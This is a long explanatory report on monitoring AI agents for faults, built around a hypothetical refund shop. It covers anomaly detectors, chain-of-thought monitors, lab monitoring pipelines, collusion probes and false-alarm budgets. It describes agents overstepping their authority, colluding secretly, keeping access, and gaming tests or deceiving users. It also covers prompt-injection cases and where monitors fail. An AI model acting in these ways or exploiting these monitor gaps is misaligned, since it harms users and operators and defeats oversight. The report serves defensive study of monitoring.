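Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs. In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if it gives the right step number and a description of the error that resembles the correct one. Liu and colleagues added the description requirement because models had scored as high as 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying the error. They compare the descriptions by matching strings of characters, which probably favours a model trained on the same data set's wording.

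Liu and colleagues conclude that general models fail to locate errors whatever their size, but the largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters. Mohammadi's 14B model, which was not trained for this task, detected 209 faults in which the agent had taken a wrong step, and it located that step every time. The two results are not directly comparable, because Mohammadi's runs were short and had a written procedure, but the conclusion about size looks premature. TrajAD's figures imply that about one in six of its verdicts was wrong.

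Its training carried over to new kinds of task. A version that had never seen the simulated physical environments reached a macro-F1 of 83.1% on them, almost the same as the 83.8% of a version trained on them. But it located only 38.3% of the errors, compared with 52.5% for the other version. More data did not always help, since training on 50,000 runs gave a higher macro-F1 (85.3%) than training on the full data set.

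The step number matters because TrajAD is meant to repair runs as well as flag them. The verifier checks a running agent at fixed intervals. If it finds an error at step l, the harness stops the agent, restores the state from before step l and lets the agent try again. Suppose the refund agent looks up the wrong order at step 1 and the verifier checks after step 2. The agent has to redo a look-up and a policy check, but no money has moved. If the verifier checks only after step 3, the shop has already paid the wrong customer, and restoring the agent's state will not recover the money. A shop would do better to check before every payment than at fixed intervals.

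An incorrect step number can also make the repair fail. If the verifier names a step later than the real error, the error stays in the history and the agent builds on it again. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the verdicts and the step numbers, but not how often a second attempt succeeded. A third of the anomalies in TrajBench are inefficiencies, so an operator who does not mind a few extra look-ups would want to leave those examples out of the training data.

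### Delay, long traces and changing verdicts

The language models in Advani's comparison took between half a second and a second to review a run. Mohammadi's 14B reviewer took 10.4 seconds on one workstation, probably largely because it wrote an explanation averaging 391 tokens (words or pieces of words). The kettle run takes about 11 seconds, so a delay of up to a second before the refund would hardly matter, but a ten-second delay would almost double its length. Reviewing the shop's 10,000 daily runs at 10.4 seconds each would take 29 hours of computing.

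Long traces cause errors as well as delay. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened runs from a test in which an agent makes bank transfers. Once the traces exceeded 30,000 tokens, standard reviewers gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. A refund run is much shorter than that, but a long coding-agent session may not be. Cutting the trace into windows keeps each review short, but it can separate the customer's message from the agent's reason. Repeating the original request at the start of every window would at least let the reviewer compare the two.

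Reviewers can also give different verdicts on the same trace. When Weng and colleagues repeated an identical prompt, using the setting that should make a model's answers least random, pairs of verdicts disagreed 0.7% to 6.8% of the time, depending on the model. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front, without changing their meaning, flipped up to another 9.1% of verdicts. Repetition alone changed 6.3% of the verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model they tested, and rewording had no greater effect than repetition.

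Other studies found more stable reviewers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 774 incomplete runs eight times each to judge whether the agent had admitted that its work was incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three reviewers each gave safety verdicts on the same cases three times. Each reviewer's three verdicts agreed for 94.0% to 98.8% of cases.

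A reviewer can make the same mistake every time it reviews a run. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three reviews, which tripled the time per run to 30.2 seconds and brought no measurable gain. Of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, 32 had not been flagged by any of the three reviews. An operator may gain more from keeping the reviewer's setup fixed. After an update to the software that runs the model, Mohammadi's reply-only reviewer changed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs, while the step-checking one changed its verdict on 8. The shop can catch such changes by adding good runs to its set of known bad ones and having the reviewer check the whole set after every update to the model, the software or the policy.

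### Cheap filters first

Reviewing every run in full is expensive, so a common design is to apply cheap detectors to all runs and send only the suspicious ones to a language model. In Google Cloud's Agent Anomaly Detection, for example, statistical screening flags sessions, a reasoning stage reads them and explains each verdict in plain language, and a third layer examines individual tool calls.

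The service looks for misuse of tools, abuse of privileges, faults that spread between agents, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources. It runs after the agent has acted, so it does not slow the agent down, but it cannot block a payment. Google Cloud's overview gives no detection rates.

In the shop, a first layer that passes on 5% of runs would leave 500 for the reviewer, which would take about an hour and a half at 10.4 seconds each. But the reviewer can't catch bad runs that the first layer drops. If the first layer passes on 70% of bad runs and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the combined recall is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. The first layer would probably drop the kettle refund with the false reason, since all of its numbers are normal.

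Random sampling helps detect faults of this kind if they are common. Suppose the shop also sends the reviewer a random 2% of the runs that the filter classifies as normal, or 190 a day. That sample would include about 11 of the 600 daily runs affected by the outdated return policy, and a reviewer that has the current policy should detect them. But any single false reason would have only a 2% chance of being in the sample.

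A blocking check can save time by reviewing only the riskiest actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. The shop could review refunds this way and let look-ups through unchecked.

AI companies also monitor their internal agents in layers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory where one model reads the activity of coding agents, a second stage filters and summarises what it flags, and a small team reads tens of cases a week. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports from Anthropic's published figures that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50. The stages between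 flagging and human review select about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so they largely determine whether a person sees one.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer can read that text along with the tool calls. In the kettle run, the reasoning might show that the agent gave the false reason deliberately. The agent would also write it before the refund, so a blocking check could use it.

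OpenAI described this method in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). A language model that read other models' written reasoning, usually called their "chain of thought", detected them subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

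Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly applied this monitoring to its internal coding agents. It has since extended the monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors examine reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI's own assessment, made after the attack, is that the current system would have caught it before the breach.

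In September OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that a similar system now covers all of the model's tool use in external deployment, at "significant compute cost". However, reasoning text may not reveal the behaviour, and OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the published figures leave out

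GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, examined how well companies' after-the-fact monitoring of their internal AI agents works in a 2026 fellowship project. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their monitoring, and concluded that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of either system.

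Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many then get through the later filters and reach a person. That number could be much smaller, because there are only about 50 human reviews for every 100,000 flags. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence that the monitor works well if the employees noticed only obvious cases.

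GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report what fraction of those attacks the human reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they might face.

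Multiplying the three fractions gives an estimate of how much of the harmful activity a company would recognise. Suppose it monitors 95% of its agents' activity, 40% of the attacks in that activity reach a person, and reviewers escalate 90% of those. Then it recognises 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 34% of attacks, even if its monitor initially flagged nearly all of them. The estimate assumes that attacks are no more likely in the unmonitored 5%, which an outsider would also want to check.

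Outside evaluators could do such checks if companies gave them access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that they examine whether monitoring covers enough activity, recognises harmful behaviour and leads to the right response. It notes that developers do not disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor. It also reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring of model training reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to score well without doing the task properly. The detection rate may be lower for hacks that Anthropic does not already know about.

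## Faults that show only across many agents or long periods

A model reviewer reads one trace at a time, and most of the detectors described so far also judge each run separately, so they can miss a fault spread across several runs. If 20 agents divide up a forbidden task, each trace may contain a single harmless-looking step. If an agent gains one new permission a month, each day's run looks normal. A fraudster can spread a scheme against a shop over three ordinary sessions, and if one is with another company's agent, the shop has no record of that session. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that none looked suspicious individually.

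### Agents, tools and data as a graph

Graph-based detection combines the records of many agents. Agents, tools and data stores are nodes, and each message or tool call is an edge from one node to another. One graph holds every edge that the system's design permits, and a second records the edges that actually occur. Suppose the shop's refund agent and its supplier-payments agent share a file of notes:

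| Unusual | Example |
|---|---|
| Node | The refund agent starts writing code, which is not part of its role |
| Edge | The refund agent messages the payments agent for the first time |
| Path | Customer's photo → refund agent → shared notes → payments agent → bank |

Every step on that path may be permitted, since the refund agent is allowed to write notes and the payments agent is allowed to read them. Together, these steps let a customer's text influence a payment to a supplier.

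*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that works on such a graph. Before the agents start, the monitor reads their roles, instructions and tool lists and draws the graph of permitted edges. A language model then proposes normal and dangerous paths, and security experts correct the list to produce a library of attack paths. The monitor does not treat every unfamiliar path as an attack because that would cause too many false positives.

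While the agents run, SentinelAgent works in three stages:

1. An event monitor collects messages and tool calls and adds them to the graph, along with current permissions and past violations.
2. A behaviour analyser checks each node and edge, using rules for permissions and language models for content. It then compares the paths with the library. If a path matches, it repeats the node and edge checks with a lower threshold. If these still find nothing wrong, a person decides.
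3. A risk responder sends an alert that names the faulty agent or tool or, for an attack path, traces where the problem entered and how it spread.

The lower threshold is reasonable because a suspicious path makes a fault more likely, so weaker evidence is enough.

He and colleagues tried it on two systems. In an email assistant, the agents followed an instruction in a malicious message to forward it to someone else. The forwarded message took the same route through the graph as an ordinary automatic reply, so only its content and the recipient's address distinguished it. The other system was Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. A text file contained a claim that it could be read only by running it as a program, along with a fake conversation in which the user agreed to this. One agent read the file, the coordinating agent passed on the request, and a third agent ran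 the code, which uploaded a local file to an outside server.

SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems, but He and colleagues give no recall or false positive rate. Advani calls the evaluation qualitative and notes that it has no latency figures. The method depends on the quality of its policies and attack-path library, and its language models can themselves be misled.

Graph detectors can also learn normal patterns of communication. Before delivering a message, *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates how it would spread through the agents. A graph neural network, which updates each node using its neighbours, estimates the resulting state of every agent and of the whole system. SAIGuard scores these states by reconstruction error, as an autoencoder does. If the error is large, it blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it. The paper reports lower attack success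 rates than with defences that isolate agents after the fact.

In a pilot with six agents, an attack on one of them changed no agent's state by more than 3.00%, but changed the combined state by 51.78%. This supports monitoring the whole system, but the size of the gap depends on how the states are combined. For example, if two agents have states of 100 and −90, the sum is 10. Changing each by 3%, to 103 and −87.3, raises the sum by 57%. The pilot's result therefore does not mean that the attack did 17 times as much damage to the system as to any agent.

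In a graph that links agents by the resources they share, a few heavily used resources can account for most of the links. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the logs of a small German wiki that thousands of agents had used as a message board. It paired edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other and found 27,162 pairs on 2,647 pages. Adding eight general pages, such as the front page, raised the total to 556,513. The shop's order database would have the same effect, because every agent uses it. A link through a rarely used file is better evidence that two agents are working together.

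The wiki also shows why a graph should be analysed together with the text of messages. Almost a third of all edits (4,320) used the vocabulary with which agents passed messages to each other. Timing alone would suggest ordinary editing sessions, because consecutive edits came from the same agent more often than chance would produce. *Colosseum* (2026) likewise argues that an audit for collusion has to analyse messages and actions together.

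### Agents that collude in secret

Reading agents' messages does not help if the agents never state their plan. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports that in one environment the transcript mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Researchers have therefore turned to probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it writes). On NARCBench, a benchmark introduced in that paper, a probe separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. A rival detector, AcMAS, from *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), scores each agent's activations at each step.

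In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out that every colluder in those tests had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. They built 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, and added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. In the committee task, three to eight agents talk for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and the colluders' target.

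| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| NARCBench's probe, colluders against refusers | AUROC 0.46 |
| AcMAS, rebuilt by Mohsin and Rahman | Flags 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers |
| Their own probe, instruction still in the agent's input | AUROC 1.00 |
| The same probe, instruction removed | AUROC 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely, instruction removed | AUROC 0.73 |

The probe trained on free choices seems to detect something about the decision, but at a false positive rate of 1% it catches only 45% of attempts. The best reader of the agents' public positions caught 5%, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target before the vote. A rule based on the votes has an AUROC of 0.990, but it can be applied only after the decision has been made. Probes did much better, with an AUROC of 0.995, on agents that got their collusive goal from training rather than from an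 instruction. Operators can use these probes only if they have access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model usually lack.

A group is also hard to find when its size and members are unknown. Suppose 20 agents out of 1,000 each score one standard deviation above normal, which is unremarkable for a single agent. If these 20 are known to belong together, their combined score of 20 is 4.5 standard deviations above the average for 20 ordinary agents. But if the monitor picks the 20 highest scores out of 1,000, they will total about 48 by chance even when every agent is ordinary.

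A scan statistic accounts for this by searching for the most suspicious group and comparing its score with the highest group scores in normal data. Mohsin and Rahman's version detected 93% of attempts in the round when the instruction arrived, with 1% false alarms, though they say it relied mostly on recognising who had received the instruction. The graph can help identify candidate groups in advance, such as all agents that wrote to the same obscure file.

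### Harm divided among sessions

One person can get a similar effect by using the same agent several times. On Monday a fraudster asks a shop's agent where an order will be delivered. On Tuesday he changes the email address on the account, and on Wednesday he reports the parcel lost and asks for store credit to be sent to the new email address. If the shop permits each of these requests, a reviewer that sees one session at a time has little reason to object.

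Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep a checklist for each user. Experts first list the components that an attack requires. A language model then reads the agent's outputs in each session and marks which components they contain. The program combines the sessions with a logical OR, so an item stays marked once any session has supplied it:

(1, 0, 0) OR (0, 1, 0) OR (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1)

Magnet flags a user when the marked items reach a set fraction of any checklist. On 336 scenarios, judging each session separately gave a recall of 44.6%. A detector that pooled the user's 20 most suspicious messages reached 72.0%, and Magnet reached 75.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions. The checklists' main advantage over pooling was against flooding. When the researchers copied one session's messages 25 times, the pooled detector's recall fell from 59% to 43% because the copies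 displaced other evidence. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%.

The checklist can catch an attack only if the experts anticipated it and the user keeps to one account. Marks also stay on the checklist indefinitely, so a busy, honest customer might complete a list by accident over several years. The shop could let old marks expire, but a fraudster could then avoid detection by waiting between steps.

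A flag also has to come before the last component takes effect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a "harm window" that runs from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one of its examples, a flag at message 25 counts as a success, but one at message 71 is too late.

### Combining weak signals

Magnet requires a list of known components, but a monitor can also combine signals that merely make a fault more likely. The likelihood ratio of a signal is its probability in a compromised system divided by its probability in a normal one. If the signals are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios:

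odds after the signals = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance on any day that somebody has compromised the shop's agents, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Each signal, such as a first message between two agents or a retry after a refusal, is three times as likely in a compromised system as in an uncompromised one.

| Independent signals | Combined ratio | Probability of compromise |
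|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 40% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 86% |

Eight signals together might justify waking someone, even if no single one would. The calculation also has to include the signals that did not appear. If each signal appears on 30% of compromised days and 10% of normal ones, its absence multiplies the odds of compromise by 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. If the shop monitors 20 signals and sees eight, the twelve absent ones reduce the probability of compromise from 40% to about 3%.

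A shared cause can distort the estimate even more. Suppose that on one day in 1,000 a software update sets off all eight signals at once, whether or not the system is compromised. Each signal still has a ratio of almost exactly 3, but the probability of seeing all eight is about 0.00107 in a compromised system and 0.00100 in a normal one. The combined ratio is therefore 1.07 instead of 6,561, and the probability of compromise stays at about 1 in 10,000.

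Murtuza's signals overlap in this way. One marks an edit that recreates a page the moderator deleted, and another marks any edit to a page in the week after a deletion. The second signal appears in 3% of all edits but in 98% of edits with the first, so including both would count nearly the same evidence twice. The shop can use past logs to estimate how often signals occur together, or it can count signals with the same cause only once. If the eight signals come from three separate causes, the ratio is 27 and the probability is 0.27%.

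### Slow widening of what an agent does

An agent's authority usually grows for good reasons. The shop might raise the refund limit before Christmas and add a customer search in spring, and never review the total:

| | Approved in January | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Order look-up, policy, refund, email | The same, plus customer search and store credit |
| Largest payment without a person | $200 | $500 |
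| Data | The order in question | All customers' orders |
| Memory | None | Notes kept between runs |

Each version needs to be compared with the last one that somebody reviewed as a whole, because a comparison with the version just before it shows only one small change.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a structured record of an agent's tools, permissions, autonomy, memory, approval requirements and logging. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, and their program found and correctly classified every change. This is expected of a program that compares labelled fields, and the method works only if the records are accurate. The shop should read the agent's current permissions from the payment and login systems, since a configuration file may be out of date.

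An agent can also start doing more without any change to its permissions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that each offered a useful but unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra detail. The models that completed over 90% of the tasks overstepped their authority in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting too much data. On 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agents, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use, and they measured single runs rather than behaviour over months. Still, the results show that the shop should check both an agent's permissions and whether the data it reads matches what the task needs.

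Over longer periods, agents can keep access after the task it was granted for has ended. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes 44 cases in which a user's grant of access lasted longer or reached further than it should have. In 28 of them, the agent carried the access into later tasks. The same study found that behaviour drifted over repeated interaction in 56 of its 695 cases. In one, customers of an office vending business gradually persuaded a Claude agent to set its prices to zero and buy a live fish.

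The length of the comparison determines whether such drift is visible. Say the refund agent grants 100 goodwill refunds a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and customers' persuasion adds one more each day. The table gives the expected change in standard deviations, assuming that days are independent:

| Comparison | One more a day for eight weeks | 60 extra on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Today with yesterday | 0.07 | 4.2 |
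| This week with last week | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| This week with the same week eight weeks ago | 10.5 | 1.6 |

The shop needs both comparisons because the short one detects only the burst and the long one detects only the drift. CUSUM would also accumulate the slow rise if its baseline stayed fixed.

### Exchanges between two organisations

All these methods require someone to hold the records. Arora told The Indian Express that when agents from different companies negotiate or exchange data, there may be no single company that sees the full chain, because part of it is on another company's system. He thinks there are no good tools yet for monitoring these exchanges.

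Suppose a customer tells a shop that a parcel never arrived. The shop's agent asks the courier's agent whether the parcel is lost. The courier's agent has no delivery scan, takes the question as a report of a loss and replies "loss recorded". The shop's agent takes this as confirmation and refunds $45. In each company's log, the decision appears to rest on information from the other. Someone would have to read both logs to see that neither company had any evidence beyond the customer's word.

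The two companies could join their records if both logged the same case number and the sending agent's identity with every message. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match messages by time and wording, which is difficult when thousands of agents send similar text.

The identifiers also have to match exactly. In the wiki data, Murtuza at first could not match any of 5,217 deletion records to the pages' edit histories, because one file put a prefix before each page name and the other did not. Correcting for the prefix matched 3,969 of them. An analyst who accepted the first result would have concluded that the agents never responded to deletions.

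Case identifiers do not reveal when one person uses several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment instruments, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses, which are harder to vary between accounts than user names, but they have not tested this. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) warns that searching linked histories raises privacy, consent and data retention problems, and that gaps remain when people use several providers or anonymous sessions.

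With a case number, the shop can ask the courier for the records of one suspicious refund without either company handing over its whole log. This helps investigate a known case, but finding a new pattern would still require comparing many cases across both companies. The gateway, not the agent, should attach the number.

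## False alarms and the choice of detector

Every kind of detector described so far flags some good runs. Harmful runs are rare, so even a small error rate on good runs can produce far more false alarms than real alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 5 of the refund agent's 10,000 daily runs are harmful. A detector with a recall of 90% flags 4.5 of them on an average day. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,995 good runs. The shop then gets about 104 alerts a day, and only about 4% of them are real. In general,

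precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate (the share of all runs that are harmful), r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise the shop's precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 8.3%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could afford only one false alarm in about 2,200 good runs.

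People tend to ignore b when they judge such a detector, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the calculation to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them hostile. If a detector caught both and raised one false alarm per 100,000 events, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised one per 1,000, its precision would be about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits such a system. His inputs were assumptions, as he acknowledged, but the conclusion holds wherever bad events are this rare.

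The rarity of harm also makes a detector look better than it is. In the shop, 99.995% of the runs that the detector passes are harmless, but so are 99.95% of all runs.

The rates also depend on what counts as one event, a choice that Axelsson thought needed more study. Anthropic found that Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If the errors are independent, a refund run with four calls has a 1.6% chance of at least one false block, and a coding session with 200 calls has a 55% chance. An operator has to make this conversion before comparing a rate per call with a rate per run.

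### Adding a second reviewer

The shop could send its 104 alerts to a second reviewer, human or model, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The reviewer would confirm about 4 of the 4.5 harmful runs and wrongly confirm 5 of the 100 good ones. That would leave about 9 alerts, 4 of them real, for a precision of 45%. Combined recall would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

This calculation assumes that the detector and the reviewer make independent errors, but the good runs that the detector flags are probably harder for the reviewer than other good runs. The honest customer with six damaged orders is unusual under a Markov chain and may look odd to a person too. A reviewer with a 5% false positive rate over all good runs would wrongly confirm about 500 of them. If those 500 include all 100 of the detector's false alarms, the reviewer removes none of the false alarms and precision stays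 at 4%. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 40 of the 100, 44 alerts remain and precision is 9%.

Shared misses are less of a problem in this arrangement. If the reviewer would miss only harmful runs that the detector has already missed, the reviewer confirms all 4.5 and the combined recall stays at 90%. Shared misses matter more when an alert from either detector is enough to start a review. Two independent detectors with 90% recall each would together miss 1% of harmful runs, but two that miss the same runs would still miss 10%.

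An operator should therefore measure the reviewer on the runs that the detector actually flags. Anthropic's figures for auto mode allow this. A fast check answers yes or no, and a slower one reasons about whatever the fast check has flagged:

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Dangerous actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check upheld about 4.7% of the false alarms and 89% of the real ones, close to the rates assumed for the shop's reviewer. Both sets came from real use, but a sample of 52 is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If 5 in 10,000 calls were dangerous, about 9% of the blocks would be justified.

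Both checks read the same text, so they can make the same mistake. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A third check of the same text would probably repeat that mistake, while a check that uses different evidence has a better chance of avoiding it. Anthropic has a separate probe that scans tool results, which the action checks never receive, for planted instructions. AWS suggests comparing alarms from cloud and network logs, scans of stored data, and scores for the quality of the agent's work. In the refund shop, checking the payment company's records would probably help more than having another language model read the same trace.

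### Alert fatigue

The last reviewer is usually a person, who may miss more of the real alarms as false ones accumulate. In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would no longer trust an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. He also cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should strike during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

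Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

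Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic does not state whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time, and people who click quickly may reach 50 prompts more often. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false positive rate for either side. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to fully explain a recall as low as 13.6%. The developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

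The testers were interrupted in the middle of other work, so their recall may not apply to staff whose job is to read alerts. Attention also seems to depend on what people are asked to approve. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Part of this gap exists because a plan contains more to disagree with, but the gap also suggests that people will examine requests that are substantial and infrequent.

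### Review capacity as a budget

A shop can't decide how many alerts it wants without knowing how many it can read. Suppose an employee has two hours a day for alerts and needs six minutes for each. The budget is 20 alerts a day. The shop runs the detector on past runs and a collection of known bad ones, and gets these results:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Precision |
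|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 5% | 505 | 4.9 | 1% |
| 70 | 90% | 1% | 104 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 85 | 70% | 0.15% | 18.5 | 3.5 | 19% |
| 95 | 40% | 0.02% | 4 | 2 | 50% |

A threshold of 85 fits the budget, and the employee would find 3.5 harmful runs a day. If the shop kept the threshold at 70 and she read a random 20 of the 104 alerts, she would find 0.9. The higher threshold has lower recall if every alert is read, but within the budget it finds about four times as many harmful runs.

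The shop can set this threshold by ranking last month's scores and picking the score that 20 runs a day exceeded. This doesn't require labelling any runs or knowing the base rate, but the shop needs labelled bad runs to estimate recall at that threshold.

Some slack is also sensible. If alerts arrive independently at an average of 18.5 a day, they will exceed 20 on about three days in ten. With an average of 13, that happens about one day in 40. Real alerts come in clusters, for example after a software update or during an attack, so the shop should treat an overflow as a warning itself. A list of the day's 20 highest scores never overflows, but its length doesn't reveal a surge, such as a day with 200 harmful runs.

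How large the review budget should be depends on how much a missed harmful run costs. Say each review costs $5 and a harmful run costs the shop $400 on average. Lowering the threshold from 85 to 70 adds 86 alerts a day, which cost $430 to review, and catches one more harmful run, so it is not quite worth it. If a harmful run cost $4,000, the lower threshold would be worth it, provided the reviewers stayed attentive when only about one in 86 of the added alerts was real.

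AI companies work with very small alert budgets. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and sent about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts to human reviewers, many of them caused by OpenAI's own deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day, or at most one per 10,000 runs, so the false positive rate at that stage must have been very low. However, we can't tell from the number of alerts how many bad runs the monitor missed.

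### How researchers test detectors

Published tests rarely use such base rates. About half of the runs in a typical test set are bad, which makes precision look far better than it would be in use. On Advani's 836 corrupted runs and 1,000 good ones, Trajectory Guard had a recall of 91% and a precision of 94%. It therefore caught about 761 bad runs and wrongly flagged about 49 good ones, a false positive rate of about 4.9%. At the shop's base rate, it would raise about 490 alerts a day, and fewer than five would be real.

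The same calculation works for other detectors:

| Detector | Precision in the test | Implied false positive rate | Alerts a day in the shop | Precision in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 94% | 4.9% | 490 | 0.9% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as reviewer, same test | 93% | 6.2% | 620 | 0.8% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic agent | 97% | 3.3% | 330 | 1.4% |
| TrajAD | 83% | roughly 17% | 1,700 | 0.2% |

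The figure for TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues, assumes that the test had equal numbers of good and bad runs, as its published accuracy implies. TrajAD, by Liu and colleagues at Shandong University, reports a strict one-to-one balance but no false positive rate.

Ranking detectors by F1 can put them in the wrong order for an operator. Gemini Flash 1.5 had a higher F1 than Trajectory Guard, 0.95 against 0.92, because it caught more of the bad runs. In the shop, it would find one more harmful run than Trajectory Guard every three days, but raise about 130 more false alarms every day. Advani also chose Trajectory Guard's threshold to maximise F1 on a balanced set. A higher threshold would suit the shop better, so the table understates how useful the method could be there. Operators could judge which detector suits them if papers published recall at several low false positive rates.

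Most test sets are too small to show that a detector meets the shop's false positive rate of 0.15%. If a detector raises no false alarms on n good runs, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A tester would therefore need 2,000 good runs without a false alarm to show that the detector meets the shop's rate. Dubey's checks on finished work raised no false alarms on 64 new good runs, so their actual rate could still be as high as 4.7%.

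Synthetic faults cause a different problem, because a detector may learn to recognise signs of the editing instead of the fault itself. In TrajAD's data, a language model wrote everything after the damaged step, so a detector could identify a bad run by the change in writing style. Real faults can also be harder to detect. Anthropic's auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out but 17% of the real dangerous actions, though these were different kinds of behaviour. Mohammadi's reviewer likewise did worse on real early stops than on artificial ones.

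Tests of detectors also need to include good runs of kinds the detector hasn't seen. Axelsson discussed an evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on new attacks but false alarms did not increase. He suspected that this was because the testers had changed the attacks but kept the same ordinary traffic. Abbasi and colleagues found that false alarms surged when agents used new tools, which supports his suspicion.

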